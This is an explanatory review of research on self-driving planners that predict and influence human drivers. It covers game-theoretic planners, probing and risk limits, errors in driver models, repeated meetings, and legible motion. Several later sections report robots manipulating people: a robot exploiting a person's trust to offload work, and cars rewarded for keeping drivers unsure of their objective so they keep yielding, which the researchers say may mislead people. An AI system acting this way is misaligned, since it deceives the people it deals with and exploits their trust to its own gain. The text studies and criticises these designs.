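Newer systems still assume that people react to the car's plan, but rely less on a single predicted reaction. *Driving is a Game*, released in December 2025, presents a planner called BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response). A neural network trained on traffic data first predicts five possible paths for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each, without taking the car's plan into account. A separate program generates 128 candidate movements for the car. BIBeR then makes ten passes through the vehicles, including the car. At each vehicle, it shifts weight towards the paths that score well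 against the other vehicles' current weights.

In each round, the software multiplies a path's weight by e^(cR), where R is the path's score for safe distance, progress and comfort, and c is the confidence term. Confidence depends on how well the reactive forecast has matched that vehicle's observed motion. Suppose the network gives a driver equal chances of braking and holding speed, and holding speed scores one point worse because the self-driving car is likely to merge. One round raises the probability of braking to 73% at full confidence, but only to 55% at a confidence of 0.2.

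The rounds approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. Neither side leads, so the driver's choice can affect the car's plan as well as the reverse. The prediction can still reinforce itself, because a more likely merge makes braking more likely, which in turn raises the merge's score. Low confidence slows this down when the driver isn't behaving as predicted.

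The researchers compared BIBeR with SPDM, a planner that generates the same candidate movements but assumes other vehicles will keep their current velocity. Scores run up to 100.

| Simulated test | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, rule-based traffic | 84.07 | 84.53 |
| Lane changes, learned traffic | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| Randomly chosen scenes, rule-based traffic | 92.54 | 93.01 |
| Randomly chosen scenes, learned traffic | 89.50 | 86.50 |

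In the tests with rule-based traffic, BIBeR first filtered its candidate plans with constant-velocity forecasts, because the neural network predicts rule-based vehicles poorly. In the tests with traffic from a learned model, which imitates human driving more closely, planning around other drivers' reactions clearly helped in lane changes but made the car somewhat worse in randomly chosen scenes, most of which involve less interaction.

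BIBeR's score on a set of 80 difficult scenes also fell, from 55.59 to 49.37, when it used a network that predicts everyone's movements jointly. The researchers explain that the planner can choose the outcome that suits the car when the forecasts are separate, but a joint forecast already determines who will yield to whom.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) develops probing further by replacing the attentive and distracted models with three intents (aggressive, neutral and cooperative). Each intent has several modes, so yielding can mean slowing gradually or braking suddenly. The car chooses actions that are expected to reduce its uncertainty about both the driver's intent and the mode. A further term pulls the car's own motion towards patterns that the designers regard as safe and cooperative,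 so the term influences the driver only through the driver's response to that motion.

The main addition is a limit on risk. For each mode, the software simulates 100 futures and averages the five highest penalties, a measure called conditional value at risk. It rejects any action if this average exceeds a set threshold. The limit is meant to prevent a problem with ordinary expected values, like the one in the merge example, in which many small gains can outweigh a rare crash.

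Chakravarty and colleagues ran 500 simulated merges and 500 simulated crossings of a junction without signals. The car succeeded in 96% of the merges, compared with 82% to 92% for three earlier planners, and in 94% of the crossings, compared with 78% to 88%. It merged in 2.03 seconds on average, while the fastest of the others took 4.72 seconds. Its average gap to other vehicles was 7.6 metres, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 metres for the others. The researchers describe the smaller gap as deliberate.

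When the car and another vehicle reach the junction together and neither has right of way, the car inches forward. The other driver takes this to mean that the car is committed to crossing first, and yields. The same movement tests the driver's intent, so the car may partly be measuring a willingness to yield that it has just created.

The tests used only simulated drivers, which follow a model of human merging and respond predictably to the probes, so the success rates may not hold if real drivers respond differently. Even with these drivers, 20 of the 500 merges failed. If each failure lost 100 points and each success gained 5, as in the merge example, a 96% success rate would average only 0.8 points per attempt. Some of the failures, however, were incomplete manoeuvres and not crashes. The researchers trace failures to cases such as dense, very fast traffic, where the car has little opportunity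 to probe. It can then mistake an aggressive driver for one who will yield, and commit to an unsafe path.

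## When the car's model of the driver is wrong

A planner that chooses moves for the reactions they bring has to predict those reactions, and every model of people gets some of them wrong. If the car picked moves at random, these errors would roughly cancel out. But it picks the move with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the move is good or because the model overrates it. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in cars that plan with a world model, a network that predicts how the whole scene will develop after each possible action. Such a planner tends to select moves whose value the model overestimates, often ones that are rare in the training data.

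### The best of ten gaps

In the merge example, the car gains 5 points by merging if the driver brakes and loses 100 if not, so merging is worthwhile only if the probability of braking is above 0.952. Suppose the car can choose among ten gaps, and the driver behind each one would brake with probability 0.90. Merging into any of them has an expected value of 105 × 0.90 − 100 = −5.5 points, so the car should wait. But the software has to estimate each probability. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.04.

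The highest of ten such estimates is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, which puts it at about 0.96. The car therefore calculates a gain of about 1 point from a merge that is really worth −5.5. The estimate for a single gap would exceed 0.952 about 10% of the time, but with ten gaps, at least one estimate exceeds it about 63% of the time. Having more options makes a bad merge more likely, even though none of the estimates has become less accurate. The BIBeR planner compares 128 candidate movements, but many are similar and probably share their errors, so the effect would be weaker than with 128 independent estimates.

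More data would help. If it cut the standard deviation to 0.02, the chance of a bad merge would drop from 63% to about 4%. But logs of competent driving contain few very late or very tight merges, and even fewer of the crashes that can follow. Suppose nine of the gaps are common, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the tenth is unusually tight, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The car would almost never merge into the nine common gaps, but it would merge into the tight one about one time in seven.

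### Drivers who were already making room

Even unlimited data can mislead the planner if human drivers merged because someone was already yielding. Suppose a log has 100 encounters at a gap. The driver behind has decided to ease off in 60 of them and not to in the other 40. The people wanting to merge can often tell which, from a wave or a flash of the headlights that the log doesn't record. They merge in 50 of the first group and in just 1 of the second. The driver behind braked in 50 of the 51 merges, so a model trained on the log puts the probability of braking after a merge at 0.98, and the planner calculates an expected gain of 2.9 points. Suppose also, for simplicity, that merging itself changes nobody's mind. Then only 60% of drivers will brake for a car that merges every time, and its merges will average −37 points each.

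The model has learned what usually happens when people are seen to merge, and the planner needs to know what will happen if the car makes itself merge. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, call the first conditional prediction and the second interventional prediction. Their criticism is aimed at networks like that of Tolstaya and colleagues, which receive the car's entire future path as an input. Such a network predicts the other driver's movements as if that driver had known the path in advance. (Sadigh's merging planner assumes this openly.)

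Tang and colleagues show the difference with two simulated cars approaching a point where their paths cross. Both are 15 metres away, with the human's car travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. A driver in the slower car would normally give way, but the robot car accelerates hard. In the conditional forecast, the human yields every time and there are no collisions. When the researchers simulate the manoeuvre itself, the human sometimes fails to yield, and otherwise brakes much later than forecast.

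They then tested Trajectron++, an established prediction network, on real traffic data. They split the car's six-second future path into three two-second parts and measured how much each part helped the network predict other vehicles' movements over the first two seconds. The second and third parts should contribute almost nothing, because drivers can't react to movements that haven't happened yet. Yet each contributed about a third as much as the first. They traced this to one connection in the network, and when they cut it, the later parts' contributions fell to about zero.

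Cutting the connection made the network score worse on one standard measure, which is based on the probability a network assigned to the recorded paths. On that measure, the original network improved by 13.4% over a version that ignored the car's plan, while the corrected network improved by only 4.8%. Errors in distance were nearly the same for both. The network that is less safe to plan with can therefore win a competition judged on recorded traffic.

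The correction stops the network from using the future, but it can't supply the wave or the flash of headlights. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the two kinds of prediction agree only when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. A human driver's decision to merge often carries such information. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) also warns that a model that accepts actions as input may still not show how others would respond to an action nobody took.

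Conditional prediction can still be useful. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner whose forecasts depended on the car's plan outperformed one whose forecasts didn't. It performed nearly as well as a planner that was given the other vehicles' true future paths. But the people driving those vehicles were responding to what the original driver did, so their paths can't show how they would have responded to a different plan.

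Newer tests make the car drive differently from the recorded driver. In the 2,636 scenes of *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the car's turns, lane changes or speed differ from the recording. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one hit the car in 83% of the scenes, so simulated drivers have to react to avoid a crash. In many earlier benchmarks, the same model controlled the car and everyone around it, so it could coordinate their movements.

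Results with an independently controlled car vary widely. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports collision rates between the car and simulated traffic of 10% to 13% for its own model, depending on the planner, and 35% to 38% for an earlier model, Nexus. In *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), a leading simulator's drivers began to react at about the right moment but reacted roughly twice as hard as real drivers. Their median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 metres per second squared, compared with 2.3 in the logs. A merge that succeeds because simulated drivers brake that hard could fail on a real road.

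### A model that never sees the driver yield

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies a model of the human driver that underestimates the car's influence. In the paper's simulation, the car starts in the middle of three lanes, with a human-driven car behind it in the middle or left lane. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The car scores best by moving left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it loses progress.

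The researchers compared two human models. One, like Sadigh's, described the driver as maximising a reward function with weights learned from data. The other was a black-box neural network that predicted what the driver would do from the cars' recent movements and the autonomous car's plan, without assuming anything about what drivers want. Both were first trained on a human driving alone.

The planner with the reward-maximising model merged in front from the start. That model had seen no reactions either, but it included a cost for being close to another car, so it predicted that the driver would slow if the car moved over. The black-box model predicted nearly the same behavior whatever the car planned, so its planner let the human go first. The researchers then gave the black-box model more data, in three ways:

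- They recorded the human near a car travelling at constant speed. This showed only mild reactions, and the network failed to extrapolate to the stronger reaction that a merge would cause.
- They let the car drive with its current model and retrained the network on what happened. The car never tried to merge in front, so it never saw anyone make room, and its predictions didn't improve in the way that mattered.
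- They added examples of a car that already knew how the simulated human would respond and drove accordingly. With these, the black-box model caught up, but it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-maximising model.

A car that overestimates how readily other drivers yield will try a bad merge and can learn from the result, though perhaps by crashing, while a car that underestimates it won't try the merge and so never discovers its mistake. The third method required copying a driver who already knows how everyone will respond, which a real car can't do. Swamy and colleagues suggest using recordings of people merging in front of other people, but the driver behind may already have been making room in those recordings.

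The comparison favoured the reward-maximising model because the simulated human was built to match its assumptions exactly. So the researchers changed the simulated human in eight ways. Some versions had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when a car came close behind, and one aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot car. The reward-maximising model still did better at first. The black-box model caught up in most cases but didn't overtake it.

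With the aggressive driver, the reward-maximising model succeeded partly because its prediction was wrong. It predicted that the driver would slow down more than they did, so merging in front looked worthwhile over the five steps the car planned ahead. A correct prediction would have made merging look worse over those five steps, even though it earned more reward over the whole drive. The car did well by its own score, but it did so by cutting in front of someone who didn't want to let it in.

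In an earlier version of the experiment, wrong predictions led to good plans for a simpler reason. The car was behind the human, and its goal was to get them to move aside. Nearly any wrong prediction had the human leaving the lane, so the car still made the right move. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to do better in general once they have enough data of the right kind. They also warn that in other settings a model's errors could make a planner's weaknesses worse.

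### Leaving room for error

One response is to make the planner more cautious when its predictions are uncertain. An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, gives a rough measure of uncertainty because the networks tend to disagree where data are scarce. The planner can then subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the car in the ten-gap example merges only if its estimate is still above 0.952 after subtracting one standard deviation. The chance of a bad merge falls from 63% to about 10%. But if a single gap has a true braking probability of 0.97, which makes merging worthwhile, the car takes it only 29% of the time instead of 67%.

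Qu and colleagues object that such penalties keep the car close to what the data already cover. Their system, SAFER, broadens the data instead. Poorly trained simulated drivers and scripted disturbances cause failures, and an expert driving program records what the car should have done at each moment. On test routes in the driving simulator CARLA, SAFER completed 95% of the route on average, the most of any method compared. Its training crashes also happened in simulation, so what it learned about other drivers' reactions is only as realistic as the simulator.

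Some planners are too optimistic even when their probabilities are correct. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between two actions. The first scores 10 or −10 points and the second 6 or 4, with even odds in both cases. The second is better on average, by 5 points to 0. But a planner that searches for the best sequence of actions and outcomes together picks the first, because it treats the outcome as something it can choose and 10 is the highest score available. In traffic, this amounts to assuming that other drivers will do whatever suits the car.

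One remedy is to separate the car's choices from everyone else's. The software pairs each possible way of driving with each predicted future, up to 256 combinations, and picks the way of driving whose worst outcome is best. In one test, the car followed a vehicle that, in half of the runs, braked hard at the last moment. A planner that aimed for the highest score in its data crashed every time this happened, while the worst-case planner never did. In a simulated town with dense traffic, the worst-case planner succeeded on 96.3% of runs, compared with 89.0% for a planner that searched actions and outcomes together. A method that learned cautious estimates of each action's value, with no worst-case search, did better than both, at 99.0%.

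In the merge example, a car using worst-case planning rejects any gap if the model predicts even one future in which the other driver doesn't brake, so it could hesitate much as the freezing robot does. Worst-case planning also doesn't protect against reactions missing from the model. A designer could remove the drivers' reactions from the model, but the car would no longer attempt merges that depend on them.

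A safety constraint can limit the harm even when the car predicts the driver wrongly. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) calculates in advance the situations in which another driver could force a collision whatever the car did. Away from these situations, the car follows its ordinary plan. Near them, the controller allows only steering and acceleration that keep the car out of them. In the merge example, the car could drift towards the line while it can still return, but it couldn't commit to a gap that is safe only if the driver brakes, however likely that is.

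The researchers tested this on a full-sized car at about 8 metres per second, while a person used a joystick to steer a virtual car carelessly into its path. With the constraint, the car was nearly as safe as with a controller that dropped the plan and took the strongest evasive action, and it needed less heavy braking and swerving. But with every controller, the car spent some time in situations that the calculation classed as unsafe. In theory, the constraint should have prevented this. Leung and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the modelled and the actual car, so the method still depends on a model of the car, though it depends less on a model of the driver. In some faster trials, the car also swerved completely out of its lane.

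### Finding the errors that change the plan

Most prediction errors do no harm. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a human model needs to be accurate only about behavior that affects how the interaction turns out. A model of the driver ahead may not need to describe where that driver looks, but if it leaves out late or very hard braking, the car won't drive defensively enough. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) use a similar idea to save computation. Their car switches from a simple human model to a more detailed one only when it estimates that the resulting change in its plan would be worth the extra computing time. In a driving simulator, it performed about as well as a car that always used the best model.

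Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, look for harmful errors after the event. They use regret, the difference between the best score the car could have had, given what people actually did, and the score of the plan it carried out:

regret = max R(plan, what people did) − R(plan carried out, what people did)

If the car merges and the driver doesn't brake, the merge scores −100 and waiting would have scored 0, so the regret is 100. If the car wrongly predicts that a distant vehicle will change lanes, but the error doesn't change its plan, the regret is zero.

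Scores don't always compare well between situations. In one simulated scene, the car expected a stopped truck to move and collided. In another, it swerved more than it needed to. The collision was clearly the worse mistake, but its regret was 11.4 and the swerve's was 11.7. The researchers therefore convert scores into probabilities, with better plans exponentially more likely, and calculate regret as the difference between those probabilities. The regret is then 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

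They applied this measure to 96 simulated drives. Only 35% of the drives with the highest regret were also among those with the largest errors in predicted position. They then retrained the prediction network on some of the drives and tested the car on others. Retraining on the 20 highest-regret drives reduced the collision penalty in difficult scenes by 65%, from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random drives reduced it only to 7.2, and retraining on all 76 available drives reduced it to 1.2. The difficult test set had just three scenes, so the exact percentages mean little. Retraining also relies on drivers continuing to behave as they did in the collected drives, and they may not once they get used to the car.

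Regret also misses the error that kept Swamy's black-box model from improving. The calculation holds people's actual movements fixed while it tries other plans for the car. Suppose the car waits and the driver keeps a steady speed. In the calculation, merging in front of that driver causes a crash, so waiting is the best plan and the regret is zero, even if the driver would have braked for a merge.

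## What happens when drivers meet the same car repeatedly

The planners described so far treat every meeting with a driver as the first. But a commuter may meet the same car, or others running the same software, every morning and learn what to expect. In the merge example, suppose a driver brakes with probability p, which is 0.98 at the first meeting and falls by 0.01 each time the car pushes in. Merging earns the car 105p − 100 points on average, which is 2.9 points at the first meeting, 1.85 at the second and 0.8 at the third. At the fourth meeting, p is 0.95, just below the break-even value of 0.952, and merging loses 0.25 points. A car that still used 0.98 for p in its human model would keep merging, and by the tenth meeting it would lose 6.55 points per merge.

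### Thirty-six meetings in a simulator

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether people's responses change in this way. They used the leader-follower planner and rewarded the car for slowing the driver down without a collision. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online. They watched an animation of the start of each meeting, then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got along the road.

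The table compares each participant's first meeting with their last. A negative value means that people passed less often, or travelled less far, in the first meeting than in the last.

| Setting | Online: chose to pass | In person: distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001 |
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
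| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |

The car's influence faded everywhere except at the online roundabout, where it was weak from the start. People there rarely yielded, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Online participants learned to ignore the car, while those at the wheel learned to anticipate and avoid it.

The in-person drivers had first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, so better car control probably doesn't explain the change. But no comparison group met a car that wasn't programmed to slow them down, so some of the extra distance may have come from getting used to sharing the simulated road with any other car.

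Drivers also respond differently depending on how an automated car drives. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the driving of 50 people in a virtual-reality simulator. In the model, drivers at a junction with no clear right of way accelerated earlier when the automated car always yielded than when it never did.

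Something similar may be happening on real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars to compare 706 lane changes in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of the others. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo car, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will yield, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably.

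Each recording lasts only nine seconds, so the data can't show whether anyone's behavior changed from one meeting to the next. Speed may also be a simpler explanation for the shorter gaps. Drivers cutting in front of the Waymo car were typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for the other lane changes, and a car that is pulling away can safely use a shorter gap. Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison with vehicles travelling at similar speeds behind the gap, but did not match how much faster the cars cutting in were going.

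### A driver model that changes at two speeds

The leader-follower planner assumes that a driver's way of reacting never changes. Sagheb and colleagues replace this assumption with a human model that has two hidden parts, a fast-changing strategy z and a slow-changing set of rules φ:

1. The driver acts on the current situation and on z, which might be "drive defensively" or "drive aggressively".
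2. The car's behavior changes z, in a way that depends on φ. A driver might start with the rule "slow down if the car merges, otherwise speed up".
3. Experience of the car gradually changes φ. After many merges, the driver's rule might become "speed up as soon as the car starts to move over".

With s for the positions and speeds of both cars, and a_R and a_H for the actions of the car and the driver, the model is

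a_H = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

If φ stays constant, the model reduces to the ones used in earlier influence-aware planners. The slow part can also represent what the driver believes about the car, such as how likely it is to give way.

The car's sensors can't measure z or φ, so the software keeps a probability distribution over their possible values and updates it based on what the driver does. The planner searches through the car's possible actions, predicts how each would change the positions, the strategy and the rules, and chooses those with the highest expected total reward over all the meetings. This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the planner can see part of the state and must infer the rest. Solving it exactly is usually infeasible, so the researchers used an approximate search.

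The merge example shows how much a car can gain by considering later meetings. Suppose each merge lowers p by 0.01, and each time the car waits, p recovers by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.98. A car that always knows p but considers only the current meeting merges at the first three meetings and then at every second one. Over ten meetings it earns 7.95 points. A car that merges at every second meeting from the start always merges when p is 0.98, and earns 14.5 points. It skips merges that would have earned points immediately so that the driver stays willing to brake.

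Sagheb and colleagues tested their planner on simulated drivers who became more assertive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six meetings. Over 100 meetings, their planner slowed these drivers more and had fewer collisions than the leader-follower planner. The simulated drivers also became defensive again after a crash. In such a model, a crash restores the car's influence, so the penalty for collisions has to outweigh that benefit.

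### Steering what a person believes

A car that edges over to make a driver brake is trying to prompt one action. A planner that includes φ can choose a movement for what the driver will learn from it, even if it gains nothing at that meeting. The driver's lasting view of the car becomes something to steer, like the car's own position. (A later section asks whether this differs in kind from steering an action.)

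*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how this can work against the person. In its example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds, and only one of them can carry plates in each round. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end. The robot loses 0.2n² points for carrying n plates in a round, and the person loses 0.25n² for carrying the same number.

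If the person knows how hard carrying plates is for the robot, the robot carries two plates in each round, scoring 2.4 points to the person's 4. If the person instead has to infer this from the robot's actions, and trusts that the robot isn't choosing those actions to influence the person's beliefs, the robot brings one plate in the first round. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two in the second. The robot's score rises to 2.8 and the person's falls to 2.

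The researchers then asked ten people to keep a simulated pendulum upright together with a virtual robot. In one version, the robot always helped. In the other, it unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved. People did put in more effort in that version (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright also fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, even though this was one of its goals in both versions. Yet they felt they understood the robot about equally well (5.45 and 5.05), so they showed little sign of doubting their false belief about its goal.

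Losey and Sadigh had a helpful use in rehabilitation in mind. A robot that assists too much can leave patients with too little to do, and one that seems less willing to help may get them to take part.

### Why an unpredictable car keeps its influence

Drivers can work around a car more easily when they know what it will do. Suppose that in the merge example, the driver loses 100 points in a crash and 3 by braking. If the driver thinks there is a probability q that the car will come over even if they don't brake, holding speed loses 100q points on average, so braking is better once q is above 3%. A driver who is certain that the car will back out has no reason to brake, but even a 5% doubt makes braking the better choice. The car can therefore keep most of its influence by leaving a little doubt, even if it nearly always backs out.

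Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, built this doubt into the planner in three ways. They added random noise to the car's actions, rewarded it for following paths it hadn't taken before, or rewarded it for keeping the person unsure of its objective. The third method changes the robot's total reward to

R + λ · H(b_next)

Here b_next is the person's predicted belief, at the next meeting, about whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions. H is the entropy of that belief, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The researchers write that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence. In simulations with five kinds of driver, this method slowed every kind more than the leader-follower planner or random noise did.

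In one experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room to fetch blocks while a drone flew across their path. Each person made 25 crossings with a leader-follower drone, which backed away whenever they came within a fixed distance, and 25 with an unpredictable one, which switched at random between a larger and a smaller distance. The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time in reverse (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). The result doesn't clearly show influence fading, because the rise in that drone's reversing time between the first eight crossings and the last eight wasn't significant (p = 0.09). Reversing time also depends on the drone's own rule, since a drone that sometimes lets people come closer before backing away may reverse less even if nobody yields to it.

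The 2025 driving study compared the full two-speed planner with two versions of the leader-follower planner, one with random noise and one without. Twenty people drove in a simulator, meeting each of the three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the two-speed planner still did at the end. Drivers made less progress with it than with either alternative in both settings (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy version. The significance tests treat 600 drives as independent observations although only 20 people made them, so they overstate how certain the results are.

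People found the two-speed car harder to predict than the other two, including the one with random noise, and felt that they changed their own driving more in response to it. Small random variations in steering and speed may therefore do little to make a car hard to predict. The two-speed car was hard to predict even though its planner was rewarded only for slowing drivers and avoiding collisions.

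### Trading influence for trust

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, write that critics could call this unpredictability "a form of strategic dishonesty", and propose signals whose rules the car commits to openly. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, instead let the designer set how much influence to give up for trust. BAIT, released in July 2026, has a fast-changing strategy like that of the 2025 model. Its slow part is a single number φ for how the driver sees the car, from 0 for assertive to 1 for defensive. The planner minimises

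β · C_infl + (1 − β) · C_trust

while treating collision avoidance and completing the merge as a separate, strict limit. The dial β runs from 0 for pure trust to 1 for pure influence. The two costs are

C_infl = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

C_trust = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

where H is the entropy of the driver's predicted belief about whether the car will yield. If φ is 0.5, H has its highest value, 1, and the influence cost is only 0.05 while the trust cost is 0.925. If φ is 0.95, the driver is nearly sure that the car will yield, and H is about 0.29. The influence cost is then 0.59 and the trust cost 0.07. Influence mode therefore favours movements that leave the driver in doubt, and trust mode favours movements that make the car's willingness to yield obvious.

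The adaptive version of BAIT switches fully to influence, rather than shifting gradually, if fewer than 60% of the car's last five merges succeeded or if its estimate of φ rises above 0.7. It switches back to trust when neither condition holds.

Thirty people drove in a simulator and met each of three versions 20 times. They then rated them on a seven-point scale, with these median scores:

| Rating | Trust only | Adaptive | Influence only |
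|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Feeling tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers made the most progress against the trust-only car, and their progress grew over the meetings as they learned that it would yield. The adaptive car limited their progress significantly more than the trust-only car did (p < 0.01) and about as much as the influence-only car. Drivers trusted the adaptive car more than the influence-only car (p = 0.0128), but their median trust rating for it was 3, still below the middle of the scale, and they felt no less tense with it.

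In a separate simulation, Mun and colleagues tested a car that was predictable but assertive. The simulated drivers' progress score was 1,963 against this car, 1,958 against the trust-only car and 1,534 against the influence-only car. The researchers conclude that a car loses influence by being predictable, whether or not drivers see it as defensive. But they had programmed the simulated driver to turn aggressive whenever its uncertainty about the car stayed low, so the result largely follows from that rule. A real driver who knows that a car will never back out may have good reason to brake.

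Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a Polaris GEM, a small electric vehicle, with a person driving a second one. In a scaled-down lane merge, the car got the other driver to yield across ten repeated meetings. Each planning step took about 0.11 seconds in simulation, and the planner ran in real time on the vehicle. The demonstration showed that the method works on hardware, but it did not compare the planner with others or collect trust ratings.

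### Punishing drivers who push in

An earlier experiment suggests that a car can also keep its influence by being predictable. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played an online game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Each crossing paid 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds it took, so people earned more by pushing in ahead of the car if it backed off.

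In the control group of 18 people, the car always did. For the other 37, it followed the right-of-way rules until someone pushed in, then punished that person in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds while sounding its horn. If the person behaved fairly in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

The researchers chose the punishment with a variation on the leader-follower game. The planner finds the policy that earns the car the most, provided that a driver who responds as well as possible earns no more than 2 cents. Without this cap, the car's best policy is to take the bridge first every time, even when the driver has the right of way, so an ordinary leader-follower planner would have the car bully the driver. Blocking the driver forever would be the harshest punishment, but it would also stop the car from finishing.

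About 15% of people in each group never pushed in. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group pushed in again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment (p = 0.0016). One participant in the control group wrote of the car's tendency to reverse, "I used it to my advantage." Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of the punished group. The punishments didn't make the car seem much less fair, as 85% of the punished group called its driving fair, compared with 91% of the control group.

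Like the long-term planners, this car acts now to change what a driver does at the next meeting, but this works only if the driver understands the rule. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't know why the car was behaving that way. They did not measure the effects of the horn and the blocking separately. On a real road, the car would also have to recognise a driver it had met before, and blocking the way for 18 seconds would delay everyone behind that driver too.

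## Motion designed to show what a robot intends

The unpredictable cars kept their influence by leaving drivers unsure what they would do, but lost trust as a result. A robot can also influence people by moving in a way that makes its intention clear, which engineers call legible motion. If a robot arm swings clearly towards one of two bottles, a person working beside it can reach for the other without waiting. The arm changes what the person does only by giving them accurate information, and few people would object to that.

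### Predictable and legible reaching

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. To produce predictable motion, a planner looks for the path the observer would consider most probable given the goal. For legible motion, it looks for the path that would make the observer assign the highest probability to the robot's actual goal.

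Both rest on a model in which the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for goal G, in the form that the group's later papers use, is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G)

Here C is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost from the start. P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to the goal before seeing the robot move, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A goal becomes less probable as the path becomes more of a detour for a robot heading there.

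Suppose two bottles stand 40 centimetres ahead of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. Each 5 centimetres of travel has a cost of 1 unit, and the observer initially thinks both bottles are equally likely to be the target. The bottles are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 20.6 centimetres from the right-hand bottle and 25 from the left, and the formula gives a probability of 0.71 that the right-hand bottle is the target.

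If the hand instead swings out until it is 15 centimetres to the right at the halfway point, it is still 20.6 centimetres from the right bottle but 32 from the left. The probability that it is reaching for the right bottle rises to 0.91. This makes the motion more legible, but it is also less predictable because the path is now about 46 centimetres long instead of 41. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict.

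Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer to people only up to a point, but the formula always favours a wider swing. At 25 centimetres to the right, it gives a probability of 0.96, although the path has grown to 57 centimetres. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the planner could exaggerate and tested paths inside and outside the limit on novices. The motion became more legible within the limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and were less confident that they knew the goal.

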